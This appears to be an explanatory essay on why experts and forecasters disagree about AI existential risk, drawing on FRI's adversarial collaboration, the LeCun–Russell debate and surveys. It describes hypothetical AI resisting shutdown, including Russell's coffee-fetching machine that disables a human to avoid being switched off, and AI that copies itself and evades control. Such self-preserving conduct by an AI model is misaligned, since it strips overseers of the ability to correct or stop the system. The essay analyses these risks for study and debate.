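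The range of opinion about difficulty among people who have thought hard about the problem may be even wider than Bensinger found, because the field probably loses researchers at both extremes. A researcher who becomes convinced that alignment is easy may move to another subject, and one who becomes convinced that it is hopeless may give up research to campaign for a ban. MIRI itself has moved towards campaigning for a pause.

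A fairer comparison would use people who had not chosen the subject because of their beliefs about it. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report come closest, because Good Judgment recruited them for their forecasting record. They were a small group judging one version of the argument, but a habit of avoiding the subject can't explain their confidence that people would contain the failures. Severin Field's survey is harder to interpret. Safety researchers in it thought AGI was nearer than academics did, but because people join the safety field expecting AGI, that gap would appear even if they and their critics disagreed only about difficulty.

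## What happens when the two sides question each other?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most careful exchange between the two sides so far. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to question each other for eight weeks.

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. FRI chose sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament and had explained their reasons well. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent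 31. Participants argued on a forum built for the project. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this more narrowly than Carlsmith did, counting only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI that seized power but left most people alive would not count.

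| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. At the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did, though some participants still felt misunderstood by the other side. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

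### Which answers would change their minds?

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The table gives the median answers to five of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
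|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

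The question about testers would do most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues show its effect on a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they found nothing, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake and Yael's combined estimate of the chance of such a finding was 22.2%, so:

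expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best crux therefore closes about 5% of the gap (5.35%, measured on a logarithmic scale). Most of that comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if testers do not find these abilities. The median sceptic would become ten times more worried if testers did find them, but gave that only a 1% chance. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would not settle the question on its own, because breaking into computers does not show that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

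The effect was partly bound to be small. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of seeing news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The question about a theoretical solution bears most directly on difficulty. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance by 2030, so they seem to agree that the theory is hard. But a solution would cut the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics evidently did not think safety depended on a theory. Some of them expected testing, ordinary research and "very good but not perfect guardrails" to be enough. The sceptics' estimate may also have stayed the same because experts picked by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted, and the sceptics did not much trust those experts.

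Both groups' views depended a great deal on whom they trusted. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, most of the concerned group would become less worried too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. On average, learning whether those researchers had become much less worried would push the groups further apart.

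People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. FRI asked participants how likely a catastrophe would be if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten raised their estimates, eight lowered them and four left them unchanged. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

### Difficulty, dates or outlook?

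Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. FRI defined the term as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If *a* is the chance of this kind of AI, it explains almost none of the 167-fold gap between the groups' final estimates. The gap then comes almost entirely from disagreement about how difficult the problem is, including containment, and how much damage a failure would do.

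If *a* is instead the chance of AI that can rival humanity as a whole, much of the disagreement is about whether this dangerous kind of AI will arrive this century, and therefore about importance. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. The sceptics thought robots would lag behind software and that people would still have to do many important tasks. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

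The size of the gap also depends on the outcome and the deadline.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the last result, that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. But the wider set of outcomes includes a halving of the population and a large fall in well-being, and people could cause several of these by misusing AI. The sceptics may therefore share the concerned group's long-run worry about AI but not its worry about alignment.

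FRI's separate estimates for different causes of extinction by 2100 are more revealing. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that people would use AI to cause extinction was 0.5%, about 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%. Its median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. A general belief that it is hard to kill everyone would lower both of the sceptics' estimates, so it can't explain why the second ratio is so much larger. The sceptics must also have doubted either that AI would develop the goal of causing extinction or that people would fail to stop it.

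Many sceptics thought the problem mattered and regarded their own risk estimates as worryingly high. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

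Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, so the concerned group may rely on theory because of what it is defending. Another agreed but thought this was little comfort, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good predictions. A third asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects. If it doesn't, the difference is specific to AI, not a general difference in outlook. FRI lists this among the questions it would like to test.

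Outlook is better treated as a source of people's estimates than as an alternative to difficulty and importance, because expecting slow change lowers people's estimates of both *a* for this century and *f*.

The sceptics' expectations about the speed of AI progress have since become somewhat less credible. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred. This is a reason to doubt the sceptics' late dates, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people can control the systems that arrive.

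### Coffee and the off switch

Public debates are less orderly, but they can show which points a disagreement depends on. In 2019 LeCun shared an opinion piece online that told readers not to fear the Terminator, and several well-known researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

LeCun's opening claim was that intelligence does not by itself bring a desire to dominate. Russell answered with an imaginary machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the machine has a button that disables the human. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *q* be the chance that the human switches the machine off. Then:

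- Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *q*
- Disabling the human is worth 1

The machine does better by pressing the button whenever *q* is above zero. It needs no survival instinct and, in Russell's words on the French site Parlons Futur, "no hatred, no desire for power". He called this a simple mathematical observation.

Bengio then asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He said designers could add new safeguards when they saw bad behaviour, and that a second machine built specifically to stop the first would win. His answer works in Russell's example. If disabling the human carries a penalty *h*, pressing the button is worth only 1 − *h*, and the machine will leave the human alone as long as *h* is larger than *q*. But if the machine could also lock the human out of the room, it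 would do so unless someone had thought to penalise that too.

The argument moved from whether a machine would have a reason to resist shutdown, to whether designers would remove that reason, and then to whether other machines could contain a failure. All three questions concern difficulty, *f*, if containment counts as part of it. The exchange did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive or how bad a takeover would be.

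In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) doubts that the exchange significantly changed anyone's mind. He thinks the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best strategy, or that a machine would learn to seek it. Russell had shown that one badly chosen objective leads to disaster, and LeCun had shown that a better one avoids it, but we can't tell from either result how often real developers will choose badly.

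A commenter on *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, and more* thought Russell and LeCun disagreed about how to do engineering. Russell wanted a theory in advance, while LeCun was content to solve problems as they came up. The commenter thought Russell would have to show what makes AI different from the many technologies for which LeCun's approach has worked. The sceptics in FRI's project similarly preferred demonstrations to theory.

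Russell discussed the subject again in 2020 with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Pinker regards safety as a normal part of engineering, so a machine that wrecked everything in pursuit of its goal would simply be badly built, which is a doubt about *f*. He also worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers such as nuclear war, which is a claim about priority. Russell responds to the engineering point by arguing that the standard way of building AI is itself at fault. If engineers give a machine a fixed objective that is slightly wrong, making it more capable only helps it pursue the wrong thing.

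*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, looks for the same kind of turning point in discussions of AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. The researchers sorted the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. They traced the dispute over existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes, especially whether designers determine a complex system's behaviour or it emerges in ways they did not plan. LeCun and Russell disagreed about much the same thing. However, podcast guests are not a representative sample of either side, and people invited to debate a danger are unlikely to dismiss it as too distant to discuss.

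### Asking around

LessWrong is an online forum where many users worry about AI. In a thread on whether the site might be wrong about the subject, one user called the ease of alignment "the core point of disagreement" between people who expect ruin and people who want to build AI faster. The same user treated the question of whether AI would matter much by 2100 as settled. People who agree on that question are naturally left to argue about difficulty, so the user's answer is weak evidence about critics elsewhere.

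The user also doubted that there was one big crux. The user said that people who lead AI research don't think alignment is easy, only easier by enough to change how they weigh the downsides and benefits, and that this gap comes from many small differences of belief and intuition. For this user, difficulty was the main disagreement but not really a crux, because their own estimate of it could change substantially without changing what they thought people should do.

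Some apparent disagreement may be unfamiliarity with the subject. In *My hobby*, Leo Gao of OpenAI (leogao, 2026) describes claiming to friends that half the people at NeurIPS would not know what AGI is. To check, he stopped people in the conference hall in 2024 and asked what the letters stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 24 knew. Because the sample was small, the true share of attendees who knew could plausibly have been anywhere from just under half to about three quarters.

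Gao did not ask people to define AGI, which they do in different ways, so the wrong answers probably don't come from a dislike of the concept. Still, one reader admitted he would probably have said no just to see what the stranger did next. Knowing the abbreviation is also weak evidence that someone has met the argument for risk. Field asked researchers about that argument more directly in a survey, and many hardly knew it. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the doubts of the sceptics in FRI's project, who had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could repeat the other side's case.

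### When will most researchers agree?

Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who expected early warnings to lead to repairs, tried in 2020 to forecast when most AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Ought, a research organisation, held a competition to predict how other people's comments would change his forecast. Shah imagined talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia, and judging three things about each:

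1. Is the person's work related to AGI?
2. Does the person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does the person think that at least one of these problems is unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

Agreement is the share of people with a yes to the first question who also have a yes to the other two. Shah wanted to know when that share would reach half. To get a yes to the second question in 2020, a researcher had to understand instrumental convergence, how systems exploit flaws in their rewards, and why it is hard to teach a machine human values.

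He first gave about a 35% chance that most AGI researchers would agree within 20 years, 30% that they would agree later this century, and 35% that they would agree after 2100 or never. He expected agreement to follow a "warning shot", a visible failure that alarms people, and to spread through the field over one to ten years. He gave a 10% chance that no significant warning would come before superintelligence, and roughly another 15% that researchers would not respond to one. After reading the comments, he raised the chance that most AGI researchers already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the chance that they would agree after 2100 or never to 40%.

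Someone can pass Shah's test without thinking the problem is hard. Ana, who trusts ordinary testing and repair, could understand the concerns, accept that they are unsolved, and think that nobody should build superintelligence until they are solved, while being almost certain that developers will solve them in time. One commenter expected most AGI researchers to agree to fix the problems first "because they think that it'll happen automatically anyway". Ben would probably not be counted, since people who hardly expect AGI seldom work on it.

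The test also counts researchers who do not understand the concerns as if they disagreed with them. Jacob Pfau, whose comment won a prize, went through the 20 most cited AI researchers and judged that about nine might qualify. He guessed that seven of the nine would accept the third statement. But he had misread the fraction and left out those who did not understand the concerns. Once he included them, his estimate for the whole group fell to between 25% and 33%. If figures like these are right, explaining the arguments to more researchers could produce Shah's majority even if none of them came to think alignment was likely to fail.
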